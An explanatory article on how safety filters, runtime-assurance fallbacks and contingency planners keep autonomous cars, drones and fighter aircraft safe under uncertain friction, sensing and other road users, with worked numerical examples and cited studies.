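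The car can lose its guarantee the instant the dry road ends. A filter that reacts only then may have no adequate response left.

The usual response is to prove safety for the worst value in a range. According to *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), the coefficient of friction between tyre and road is typically 0.7 to 0.9 on dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 on wet ones and 0.2 to 0.4 on ice. Multiplying the coefficient by 9.8 m/s² gives the maximum deceleration the tyres can provide. The assumed 4 m/s² needs a coefficient of about 0.41, so that assumption would have held on almost any ordinary wet road. The slick road's 3 m/s² corresponds to 0.31, within the range for ice.

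To cover ice as well, a designer would have to set *a* to about 2 m/s². At 30 metres per second the car would then need 225 clear metres, even on a dry road where it could stop in 66. With 142.5 metres clear, its highest permitted speed would fall from about 34 to 24 metres per second. According to *VLM-CASE* (2026), which cites work by Philip Koopman and colleagues, this problem is general because friction and braking vary so much that parameters fixed at design time are either unsafe or overly conservative.

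The car could instead estimate friction as it drives and adjust a to match. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* does this using Bayesian statistics to update the estimate with each measurement. This recovers much of the lost speed on dry roads, but tyre measurements from a dry stretch can't reveal a patch of ice 100 metres ahead. To handle such ice, the car needs a forecast, a camera that can recognise ice, or a cautious default.

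### When the measurements are wrong

So far the car's measurements of gap and speed have been exact. If the gap could be 5 metres shorter than measured and the speed 1 metre per second higher, the filter can use the worst-case values of 137.5 metres and 31 metres per second. The margin then drops from 30 metres to about 17, and the required braking rises from 2 to about 2.9 m/s².

A fixed allowance like this works only while the error stays within it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) points out that the error changes as the vehicle moves and takes new measurements, so an allowance that is large enough now may be too small a second later. In the paper's version of the Hamilton-Jacobi game, the state consists of the estimate and its current uncertainty. The adversary chooses any physical disturbances and, within limits, how far each measurement departs from the estimator's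 prediction. The failure set expands with the uncertainty in position.

For two position coordinates, with the limits set at three standard deviations, the method guarantees that a certified system is outside the true failure set with a probability of at least 98.9% at any given instant. This holds if the errors follow a normal distribution and the estimator's reported accuracy is correct. Paudel and Borquez don't prove that the system has a 98.9% chance of completing a whole journey without a collision.

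They tested the method in simulation on a car that steers past an obstacle while driving away from a radio beacon. The car's position measurements get noisier with distance from the beacon. Across 2,000 runs, the car collided in 61% of cases with an ordinary reachability filter that treated the estimate as exact, and in 93% with no filter. The new filter prevented every collision. So did an ordinary filter with a constant allowance for the largest uncertainty, but it intervened in 49% of time steps, compared with 29% for the new one.

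The method was more restrictive in a simulated pursuit, where the sensors were deliberately very noisy and the pursuer made the worst possible turns. The ordinary filter left collision rates of 24% to 30%, depending on the initial uncertainty, and the new one cut them to between 0.1% and 2.5%. But its unsafe region was on average 14 to 37 times as large, and it took over from the main controller in more than 90% of runs.

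### Agreeing on the worst case

Unlike road friction, which has physical limits, the behaviour of other drivers has few useful limits. A car boxed in by traffic on all sides cannot prevent every possible crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye conclude that absolute safety is impossible on a shared road. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), instead aims for a car that never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others. It turns the legal duty of care into formulas whose parameters are to be settled with regulators.

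The best known of these formulas gives the minimum distance behind another car. As set out in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), it is

minimum distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f)

The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to b_f. During a response time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at up to a, and then it brakes at bᵣ or harder. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies safety theorems for RSS, both for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

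The required distance depends heavily on how hard the front car is assumed to brake. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and bᵣ = 4 m/s². The rear car must stay 114 metres behind if the front car may brake at up to 10 m/s², but only 69 metres behind if the limit is 5 m/s².

Both figures have a precedent in regulation. The IEEE 2846 working group's overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) cites a German rule that lets developers assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². It also treats 5 m/s², the UN lane-keeping regulation's threshold for emergency manoeuvres, as a limit on what is reasonably foreseeable. According to the overview, these were the only such assumptions in regulation at the time.

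IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in several common scenarios. Under the standard, behaviour is reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". When an automated vehicle follows another vehicle, for instance, developers must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle ahead. In the overview, these limits appear as symbols without values. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on choosing them.

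Agreed assumptions let manufacturers, regulators and courts judge a car by the same rule, but the assumptions can be wrong. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it. In the example, the rear car needs 159 metres to stop and has little more than 114, so it may crash even though it kept the required distance.

IEEE 2846 also covers only part of the problem. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG*, the standard does not address perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. Its assumptions concern other road users, so it would not have corrected the false braking figure on the slick road either.

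### The robot that freezes

Each of these replies protects against more possibilities by permitting fewer actions. Assumptions about pedestrians show how restrictive this can become. In the studies that the IEEE working group reviewed, pedestrians at crossings walked at about 1.5 metres per second on average, but the highest running speed was 12.4 metres per second. Someone standing 12 metres from a car's lane would reach it in eight seconds at the average walking speed and in less than one second at the highest running speed. A car programmed to allow for that running speed from everyone on the pavement could hardly move through a town centre.

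The freezing robot problem recurs here because the controlled invariant set shrinks as the assumed behaviour gets worse, and it may disappear. The filter then has no command that satisfies its condition. This can happen even with an isolated obstacle. In Paudel and Borquez's beacon simulation, a competing filter based on barrier functions found no valid command in 13% of time steps, typically when the car was heading straight at the centre of the obstacle and a small turn either way made no immediate difference.

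A stationary robot isn't necessarily safe, because others may run into it. Overly defensive driving would also confuse human drivers and block traffic, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness one of the three aims of RSS. RSS therefore doesn't guard against everything other road users could physically do, and it accepts the crashes that may follow when someone else is at fault.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, give three conditions under which worst-case control is suitable. Engineers must be able to determine the limits of the disturbances with enough certainty, those limits must not change unexpectedly, and the resulting controller must not be too cautious to use. They report that worst-case control has had great success in aerospace, where the first two conditions are easier to meet. A motorway with only vehicles on it comes fairly close to meeting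 the conditions. On a crowded pavement, wide limits make the controller too cautious, but engineers can't be certain enough that narrower ones will hold. This is one reason some planners instead allow a small, stated probability of breaking a constraint.

### Certificates that a machine has learned

Much recent work uses neural networks to represent value functions or barrier functions for systems with many variables, because grids become too large. Paudel and Borquez handled problems with nine variables using DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at randomly sampled states. A grid with 100 points per variable would need 10¹⁸ points for such a problem. In the pursuit problem, they could compare part of the learned unsafe set with an exact calculation on a grid, and the overlap was 92% to 95% of the two sets' combined area.

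That is accurate for an approximation, but the disagreement is likely to lie along the boundary, where the filter has to act. A network can also satisfy a condition at a million sampled states and violate it between them. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) holds that penalising violations at sampled states does not by itself make a network a certificate. It adds that several methods which reuse a learned barrier for new robots or larger teams never verify it, so the only evidence that it still works is experimental.

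Verification means checking the condition at every state in a region. This is possible for networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions, so a verifier can check each one exactly. Other methods use SMT solvers, programs that search for values that violate a logical or arithmetic condition, or prove that none exist. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods rely heavily on such solvers and scale poorly to deep networks because the solvers' running time grows exponentially.

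Researchers usually train a network, check it for violations and train it again. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and checking. The method trains on whole sets of states instead of individual points and uses an error measure that covers every condition of the certificate. If the error reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate check. In the experiments, the method scaled well as the number of variables grew. *LLM2Cert* (2026) keeps the two steps separate. A language model writes the certificate, then an SMT solver and the proof assistant Lean check it.

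According to Zheng and colleagues, rigorously certifying learned functions is still an open problem for the sudden changes that endanger vehicles, such as a failed part or a car cutting in. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that most verification methods also assume the system's equations are fully known. A verifier given a braking limit of 4 m/s² would therefore approve a learned certificate for the slick road, just as the formula did.

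## Keeping a verified fallback ready at every step

Large neural networks are hard to verify, so many engineers leave the main controller unverified. Instead, they verify a simple controller that can rescue the system, together with the logic that decides when it takes over. If the rescue always works, the main controller can be badly trained or full of bugs without causing harm.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors. Sha's Simplex architecture pairs an advanced but unverified controller with a trusted one that performs worse but is simple enough to analyse completely. Switching logic monitors the system and hands control to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover the system.

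Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* points out that verifying the fallback doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex. This matters most where the required reliability is too high to demonstrate by testing. Commercial aviation demands strict evidence of safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

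### Propose, check, act

Most versions repeat the same steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. A checker predicts the states that the action could lead to. It then looks for a fallback that would take the system from any of them to a recovery set, without a failure on the way. A recovery set is a set of states in which a simple policy can keep the system safe indefinitely.
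3. If the checker finds such a fallback, the system executes the action and stores the fallback.
4. If it doesn't, the system discards the action and follows the fallback it stored last time.

The car from the earlier examples travels at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 4 m/s². Its fallback is full braking, which takes 112.5 metres, and its recovery set contains every state in which it has stopped short of the obstacle. Every half second, the planner proposes holding the current speed for another half second. With 150 metres clear, the first proposal would leave 135 metres, so it passes. The second would leave 120 metres and also passes. The third would leave 105 metres, which is too short, so the car rejects it and begins the full braking it stored one step earlier. It stops 7.5 metres from the obstacle.

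The barrier-function filter with α = 0.5 would already have required braking at 1.5 m/s² with 150 metres clear. A plain Simplex switch intervenes later and brakes harder.

### Why the guarantee carries forward

The proof is by induction. Suppose the system has a stored fallback that works from its current state. If the next proposal passes the check, the system has a new fallback that works from wherever the action leads. If the proposal fails, the system takes one step of the old fallback, and the rest still works from there. Once the fallback has brought the system into the recovery set, the simple policy keeps it there. So if a working fallback exists at the start, one exists at every later step, whatever the main controller proposes.

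Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues state three assumptions for their version of this argument. The checker must be sound, meaning it never approves an unsafe action. The system must start in a set of states from which the safety software can always produce a safe action that leads back into the set. The software must also operate within the conditions for which its designers showed that the first two assumptions hold. These conditions include how hard the brakes can work, how large the disturbances can be and how accurate the sensors are. The check must also finish in time, or the prediction must allow for the delay.

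If the checker rejects a safe action or misses an available fallback, the system brakes or turns back unnecessarily, but this endangers no one. Engineers can therefore use crude, fast approximations in the checker, as long as these never lead it to approve an unsafe action.

The induction depends on the stored plan, not on the quality of whatever produced it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses this to remove the need for a backup controller verified in advance. The architecture checks the backup's output at run time instead, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

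### Four ways to find a fallback

The methods differ mainly in when they do the hard calculation and what they assume the system can still sense.

Backup barrier functions use a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, which the computer simulates from the current state. If the simulated path avoids every failure state and ends within a fixed time in a small set already known to be safe, the current state is safe too. This avoids having to compute the whole safe set on a grid in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls a safe set of this kind implicit, and notes that computers have only recently become fast enough to simulate complicated systems this way during operation. The filter can apply a barrier condition along the simulated path and adjust commands gradually instead of switching abruptly. However, a state counts as safe only if this particular backup can bring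 the system to safety from there. If the backup only brakes, a car that can no longer stop before an obstacle is outside the set, even if it could still swerve around it.

With a control envelope, the hard work happens at the design stage. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that derives the conditions under which each action is safe. Engineers supply the equations of motion and the list of possible actions, and leave the conditions blank. The program fills in the blanks with formulas by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment.

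Their main example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. It is at position p with speed v, and it can either accelerate at A or brake at B. Its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. The program finds that the train can stay safe only if

e − p > v²/(2B)

and that it may accelerate only if

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

The first two terms of the second formula give the distance covered while accelerating until the next decision. The last term gives the distance needed to stop from the higher speed. At 30 metres per second, with B = 1 m/s², A = 0.5 m/s² and T = 1 second, the train needs more than 450 metres to be safe and more than about 495 metres to accelerate. Between those distances it must brake. The onboard checker only has to evaluate an inequality, whatever software proposes the acceleration.

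CESAR also has to prove that at least one action is always permitted inside the envelope, because otherwise the system could be left without a fallback. For the train, braking forever is enough. Other systems have to change actions to stay safe, such as a robot that steers around an obstacle and then straightens up. CESAR can search for fallbacks for these systems that switch actions up to a chosen number of times. A low limit keeps the formulas manageable but may exclude states from which a longer sequence would keep the system safe. The envelope is then smaller than it could be, but still safe.

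Traffic is too varied for a formula derived at the design stage. In Christian Pek and Matthias Althoff's fail-safe trajectory method for road vehicles, the car plans a new fallback in every cycle. It predicts every place that other road users could reach while obeying the traffic rules. It then plans its intended trajectory and a second one that branches off after the first part, avoids all those places and ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. The car commits to the first part only if the second trajectory exists. For example, it can start to pull out to overtake a lorry only if it could still drop back behind the lorry after that first part, whatever the oncoming traffic lawfully did.

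Like Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a verified fallback keeps the car from causing a collision but does not guarantee safety when somebody else breaks the rules. It gives the car more freedom than a single built-in backup because it can combine steering and braking to suit the road ahead. But the car has to find and check a new trajectory within a fraction of a second. If it can't, it must use the previously verified one, even when a better one exists.

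### A fallback that works without the camera

Backup barriers, envelopes and fail-safe trajectories all need a reasonable estimate of the system's state. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers robots that depend on a neural network to interpret camera images. When that network fails, the robot may have no estimate of its position at all, so it cannot use a fallback that requires one.

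Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short way ahead, executes the first step and plans again. Fallback-Safe MPC makes two plans at each step. The nominal plan uses the camera, and the fallback plan uses only simpler measurements that the designers assume will stay accurate, such as the robot's speed. Both plans begin with the same action, so the robot can still follow either plan after taking it. If a runtime monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the robot follows the rest of the stored fallback plan.

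The recovery set has to work without the camera as well. If g(x) is the simple measurement available in state x, and π is the recovery policy, the requirement is

f(x, π(g(x)), d) stays in the recovery set, for every x in the set and every permitted disturbance d

For a delivery drone, the recovery set might contain all states in which it has landed in a field. Once there, its policy is to leave the motors off, which it can do without seeing anything. Landing on a road would not count, so the fallback is safe only if the drone's planned route always keeps a field within reach. The method changes the normal flight path to ensure this.

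Sinha and colleagues first simulated a drone with a simplified, two-dimensional model. The drone planned every 0.15 seconds in wind that could push it sideways at about 0.33 metres per second. Its camera normally located it to within a box 10 centimetres wide, but after a fault the position readings became random. In a landing test, the fallback was to climb away using only the drone's orientation and velocity. When vision failed 1.5 seconds into the run, the drone crashed under a conventional MPC controller that relied on the camera, but under Fallback-Safe MPC it aborted the landing and flew away.

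In a second test, the drone had to cross a strip of ground that represented a busy road, with safe landing areas on both sides. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed down and kept the near side within reach until it had found a safe path to the far side. A competing controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and it came down on the road. Both controllers could replan, but only Fallback-Safe MPC had avoided places where replanning couldn't help. In these drone tests, Fallback-Safe MPC had a perfect monitor that detected every fault immediately, so the tests don't show what happens when an alarm is late.

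The third experiment used an imperfect monitor. An aircraft taxied along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. Its neural network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, but the simulator added rain, snow and darkness. The network estimated the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, while internal sensors measured speed. The controller could tolerate errors of up to 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in distance. Beyond that, the fallback was to brake to a stop.

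The researchers used 100 runs to calibrate the monitor and 900 to test the whole system. With a permitted failure risk of 10% per run, the aircraft never left its part of the runway. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would have left that area without the intervention. False alarms were close to zero even with a permitted risk as low as 5%.

These results support the method in one simulated setting, and the guarantee is weak. A 10% risk per run is far higher than one failure in a billion flight hours. To guarantee a risk of δ without constant alarms, the monitor needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded runs in which perception failed. Ten such runs are enough for 10%, but a risk of one in a million would take a million. The guarantee also weakens if conditions in service differ from those during calibration. Once the fallback has started, the method cannot return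 to normal operation, which is acceptable for one landing but awkward for a fleet.

### Twelve F-16s

The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), where the unverified main controller is a human pilot. The system takes over when a fighter pilot is about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

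Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that Auto GCAS starts a recovery when the aircraft's predicted trajectory touches a profile of the terrain. The aircraft then rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. According to Lockheed Martin, the system bases its prediction on navigation data, stored terrain maps and the aircraft's own performance, acts at the last instant, and can be overridden by the pilot. Acting this late leaves pilots free to fly low on purpose.

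*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed three times for the student to recover, but could control the F-16 only through the unconscious pilot. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

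Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, when announcing that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. The total may omit recent cases, since Lockheed Martin's account still describes the system's June 2019 introduction on the F-35 as a plan. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

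Counting rescues involves judgement. The Air Force Safety Center also credits the technology with saving three F-22s, which use a different version, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of those cases, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot heard the system's warning and pulled up without its help.

The rescues show that a fixed manoeuvre and a last-moment trigger can work outside the laboratory, even when the main controller has stopped working. The system's failure rate can't be calculated from them, because nobody publishes a matching count of the crashes it should have prevented but didn't. AFRL, one of the system's developers, estimates that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. The US Navy is convinced enough to begin fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports.

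Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a driverless car, because the ground doesn't move and the sky above it is usually empty. Its fallback is a climb, which can last only as long as the fuel, but it just has to keep the aircraft safe until the pilot wakes up.

### The price of a cautious backup

A system with a guaranteed fallback may go only where the fallback can rescue it. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of Synergistic Simplex, shows how much this can cost a driverless car. Its main layer finds obstacles with machine learning, while its safety layer uses lidar and a conventional algorithm that engineers can analyse. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

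y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Small obstacles therefore have to be closer before the guarantee applies, and the car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance.

Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres. The safety layer is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 40 metres away. With braking at 4 m/s² and no delay, the car is guaranteed to stop for it only at speeds up to about 64 km/h. If the designers consider only obstacles at least a metre high, the range grows to 90 metres and the limit to about 97 km/h. A machine-learning system that reliably detects the smaller obstacle at 200 metres would not raise either limit, because the guarantee does not rely on that system.

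The safety layer in Perception Simplex also has only one response, a complete stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues note that such cautious designs can reduce performance substantially even when the machine learning has no fault. They propose that when the checker rejects an action, the safety layer sends the main layer the limit that the action broke and requests another proposal. The safety layer overrides the main layer only if the second proposal fails too. The car might then steer round an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. This doesn't reduce safety, since the second proposal has to pass the same check as the first.

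The other, more contentious change lets the safety layer use some of the machine-learning layer's output, such as the position of the lane markings. Certification standards prohibit this, but it means the car need not stop for an obstacle beside the road. The proposal rests on an analysis of how faults spread from one function to another. It makes the safety layer depend partly on the machine-learning layer, while the Simplex argument calls for keeping the two separate.

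### When both layers fail together

Suppose a main controller needs rescuing once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails in one rescue out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the system comes to harm once in a million hours. If instead 5% of the emergencies have a cause that also disables the backup, the system comes to harm about once in 20,000 hours, fifty times as often. Making the backup ten times as reliable in the remaining emergencies would hardly change that figure.

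Running two copies of the same software doesn't help, because both contain the same design faults. Simplex designs therefore use different algorithms or sensors in the two layers. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output, even though both may process the same sensor data. An error in one detector's output therefore can't pass to the other, but a muddy lens could still degrade both at once.

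The switch can fail for the same reasons as the backup. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It uses them to decide when to act and to judge whether the recovery will clear the ground. If the position is wrong, the system may compare the aircraft's path with the wrong terrain and never start the manoeuvre. The database also doesn't contain other aircraft, and Lockheed Martin and the US government developed a separate system to avoid mid-air collisions.

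Even with independent software and sensors, the trusted controller usually has to use the same brakes, tyres and power supply as the main one. It protects against bad commands, but not against a worn-out brake. Designers can account for such faults by checking that the fallback would still work after them. A car that must be able to stop even after losing half its braking force needs twice as much clear road. Each further fault that designers include can shrink the permitted set again.

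*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* presents run time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, but says developers should still have some confidence in the main controller. If the backup constantly has to take over, it has more chances to fail.

The supervisor must also choose the right fallback. In Zheng and colleagues' formal version of this approach, each kind of fault has its own safe set, and the supervisor must be given the fault type or infer it reliably. A car with a burst tyre may need to brake gently, while one that is losing power may need to stop before its reserve runs out. If the supervisor treats a burst tyre as a loss of power, it could order hard braking that sends the car into a spin.

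## Planning for several futures before knowing which is real

A supervisor that picks a fallback to suit the fault must first identify the fault, and by then the car may have no adequate response left. Some engineers therefore want the system to act earlier, while several futures are still plausible, in a way that lets it survive any of them.

Hidden road users are the clearest example of the problem. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions that Waymo reported between October 2023 and April 2024. In San Francisco, one of its driverless cars hit a car that had been hidden behind a city bus, and another hit a cyclist who had been hidden behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, an SUV in the next lane blocked the view of a vehicle turning left. The injuries were minor, and the reports assign no blame.

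### Fifteen metres of warning

Suppose a parked van hides a pedestrian until the car is 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The car needs half a second to react, then brakes at 5 m/s², and has no room to swerve. At speed v it covers 0.5v metres while reacting and v²/10 metres while braking, so it can stop in time only if

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 15

The highest speed that satisfies this is 10 m/s (36 km/h), at which the car travels 5 metres before braking and 10 while braking. At 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), it needs 7 + 19.6 = 26.6 metres to stop. It would hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h, and no later fallback can help. Even with no reaction delay, the car would need 19.6 metres.

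The car can avoid this only by slowing down before it detects anyone. Slowing from 14 to 10 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes two seconds and 24 metres. If the crossing is clear, the car can speed up again at the same rate. This adds about 0.7 seconds to the trip, allowing for the half second the car travels at 10 m/s while it registers that nobody is there.

### When the mode is still open

Zheng and colleagues treat such events as jumps between discrete modes. A mode is a label for the situation, such as "crossing clear" or "pedestrian crossing", "tyre intact" or "tyre burst". If σ is the current mode, the equation of motion becomes

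x(next) = f_σ(x, u)

The mode can also change which states are safe and what the sensors measure. A contingency is a safety-relevant jump from one mode to another. Engineers know in advance what form it could take, but not whether or when it will happen. Ordinary sensor noise is not a contingency, because it varies within a mode.

Reactive methods assume that the system knows the mode or can infer it reliably, though the mode may change. For example, a reactive method can handle a crossing that the car knows will be clear for two seconds and then occupied. Proactive methods are for situations in which several modes still fit the available information. Even if another driver has only a 5% chance of cutting in, the car has to be ready for both outcomes.

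A reactive method fails if the mode changes when the car is already in the new mode's backward reachable set, the set of states from which every permitted control leads to failure. At 14 m/s and 15 metres from the crossing, the car is safe if the crossing is clear but bound to crash if a pedestrian is there.

Zheng and colleagues regard reactive and proactive approaches as complementary. They find that engineers mostly handle faults inside the vehicle reactively, because parts often fail abruptly and the priority is then to stabilise the car or stop it. Proactive methods are increasingly common where the uncertainty is about what other people will do.

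### A plan with branches

Proactive planners commonly use contingency model predictive control (contingency MPC), which plans over a scenario tree. The tree has a shared trunk, which the car follows whichever future occurs, and one branch for each future. In the parked van example, the car slows to 10 m/s along the trunk, then speeds up again on one branch and brakes to a stop on the other. As in other forms of MPC, the car carries out only the first action and then plans again.

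The computer chooses the commands for all branches together. It minimises the weighted sum of their costs, such as delay and discomfort, and requires every branch to stay safe. It must also obey a rule called non-anticipativity. For any two branches b and c,

u_b(k) = u_c(k) at every step k before τ(b, c)

where τ(b, c) is the first step at which the car can tell the two futures apart. Without this rule, the computer could cheat by holding 14 m/s in the branch with no pedestrian and slowing early in the other, as if the car already knew which future it was in.

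A fixed list of commands that is safe in both futures would have to stop the car short of the crossing whether or not anyone was there. The tree lets the car keep moving because it accounts for the car seeing more as it gets closer.

Each branch must also end safely, because a five-second plan could avoid every collision within that time and still finish at full speed one metre from a parked lorry. Zheng and colleagues therefore require each branch to end in a controlled invariant set for its mode, where a simple policy can keep the car safe from then on. In the pedestrian branch, this set could be the states in which the car has stopped before the crossing.

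The planner must also decide how long the trunk should be. If the branches separate too early, the car may commit before it knows enough, and if they separate too late, it may miss a gap in traffic or run out of road. In a simulated junction in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025), the car needed 1.7 seconds to become sufficiently sure what other road users would do, but its preferred options allowed it to wait only 0.9 seconds. The planner replaced the most ambitious option with a more cautious one that allowed the longer wait, and the car completed its turn.

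### Branching planners in simulation

Nyberg and colleagues tested a planner on a problem much like the van's. A simulated car drives over a crest that shortens its view from 50 metres to 15. The car starts at 14 m/s, has a target speed of 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². A stationary vehicle is hidden beyond the crest in one version, and the road is empty in the other.

A planner that ignored hidden vehicles kept its speed and could not stop in time. With a safety filter that allowed for hidden vehicles, the same planner stopped, but only by braking hard after about two seconds. The filtered planner braked just as hard when the road was empty, then accelerated rapidly until the filter restricted it again. The tree planner slowed down early enough that the filter never intervened, and it stopped for the hidden vehicle.

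The filter alone was therefore enough to prevent the crash, and branching made the drive smoother. The argument against late fallbacks applies to systems that wait until they detect the hazard, but it applies less to a filter that checks every step for hazards the car can't yet detect, since that filter already allows for more than one future.

Bouzidi and colleagues compared planners in 100 simulated attempts to merge into a gap, with three other vehicles nearby. A neural network predicted six possible movements for each vehicle. Some of their results were:

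| Planner | Merged | Gave up | Collided | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plan for the likeliest prediction | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One plan to suit four predictions | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Four branches, one per prediction | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
| Two branches, similar predictions combined | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |

A single plan designed to suit four predictions avoided collisions, but it gave up about three times as often as the planner with two branches. One would expect this advantage for the two-branch planner, because it counts on later information. However, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The simulated drivers also followed a standard car-following formula, so they were probably more predictable than people.

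Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, measured how often anticipation is necessary. They inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic. A program given every road user's future movements then searched up to 1,316 manoeuvres for one that would keep a reference car safe. They labelled an encounter "Anticipatory" if no manoeuvre worked once the hazard was visible, but one would have worked with an earlier view.

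In the 61 pedestrian encounters of this type, a simple driving program that responded only to visible traffic hit the pedestrian every time, which was almost guaranteed because it had the same limits as the reference car. A version that planned for possible hidden hazards collided in 23.7% of cases, and one that drove more slowly collided in 11.6%. With the pedestrian removed, the slower version typically covered 23.9 metres in four seconds, compared with 17.1 for the version that planned for hazards. For hidden vehicles, planning for hazards allowed more progress than driving slowly (49.3 metres against 36.7) but led to more collisions (16.0% against 11.1%). Planning for hidden hazards prevented many pedestrian collisions, but this way of modelling them was no better than driving more slowly.

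Ma and colleagues also examined 56 encounters in which another planner, PDM-Closed, crashed when its view was blocked but not when it was clear. In 35 of them, a safe manoeuvre still existed after the hazard appeared, so a better reaction would have been enough to avoid the crash. Slowing the reference car by 20% also removed the need for anticipation in about half of the pedestrian and cyclist encounters that had required it.

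### How much risk to accept

To avoid the freezing robot problem, many planners use a chance constraint, which allows a small, stated probability of failure ε:

P(the system stays safe) ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a pedestrian steps out from behind the van. With ε set at 1%, the car may pass at 14 m/s, even though it would hit anyone who did step out. The constraint limits how often the car fails, but it does not guarantee that the car can still respond if the unlikely event happens, and it does not limit the severity of a crash.

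A risk tolerance also means little without a period or a number of events. A car that accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting someone at each van and passes 50 vans a day has a 4.9% chance of hitting someone that day, if the risks are independent. Zheng and colleagues apply ε to the system's whole future, with no end date, which is far stricter because any fixed risk per van would eventually push the total risk above ε. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can't enforce such a limit by itself.

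Averages describe rare disasters poorly. Wang and Chapman place risk-averse control between planning for the average outcome and planning for the worst. Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty*, describe two measures that focus on bad outcomes. Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold at which the worst outcomes begin, for example the worst 1%. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average outcome beyond that threshold.

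The van example shows the difference, with impact speed as the measure of harm. At 14 m/s, the car hits the pedestrian in one pass in 1,000, at 39 km/h. The 1% VaR is zero because collisions make up only a tenth of the worst 1% of passes. The 1% CVaR is the average impact speed over that worst 1%, which is 3.9 km/h. If the car passes at 20 m/s instead, the impact speed in a collision rises to about 67 km/h. The chance of a collision and the VaR stay the same, but the CVaR rises to 6.7 km/h.

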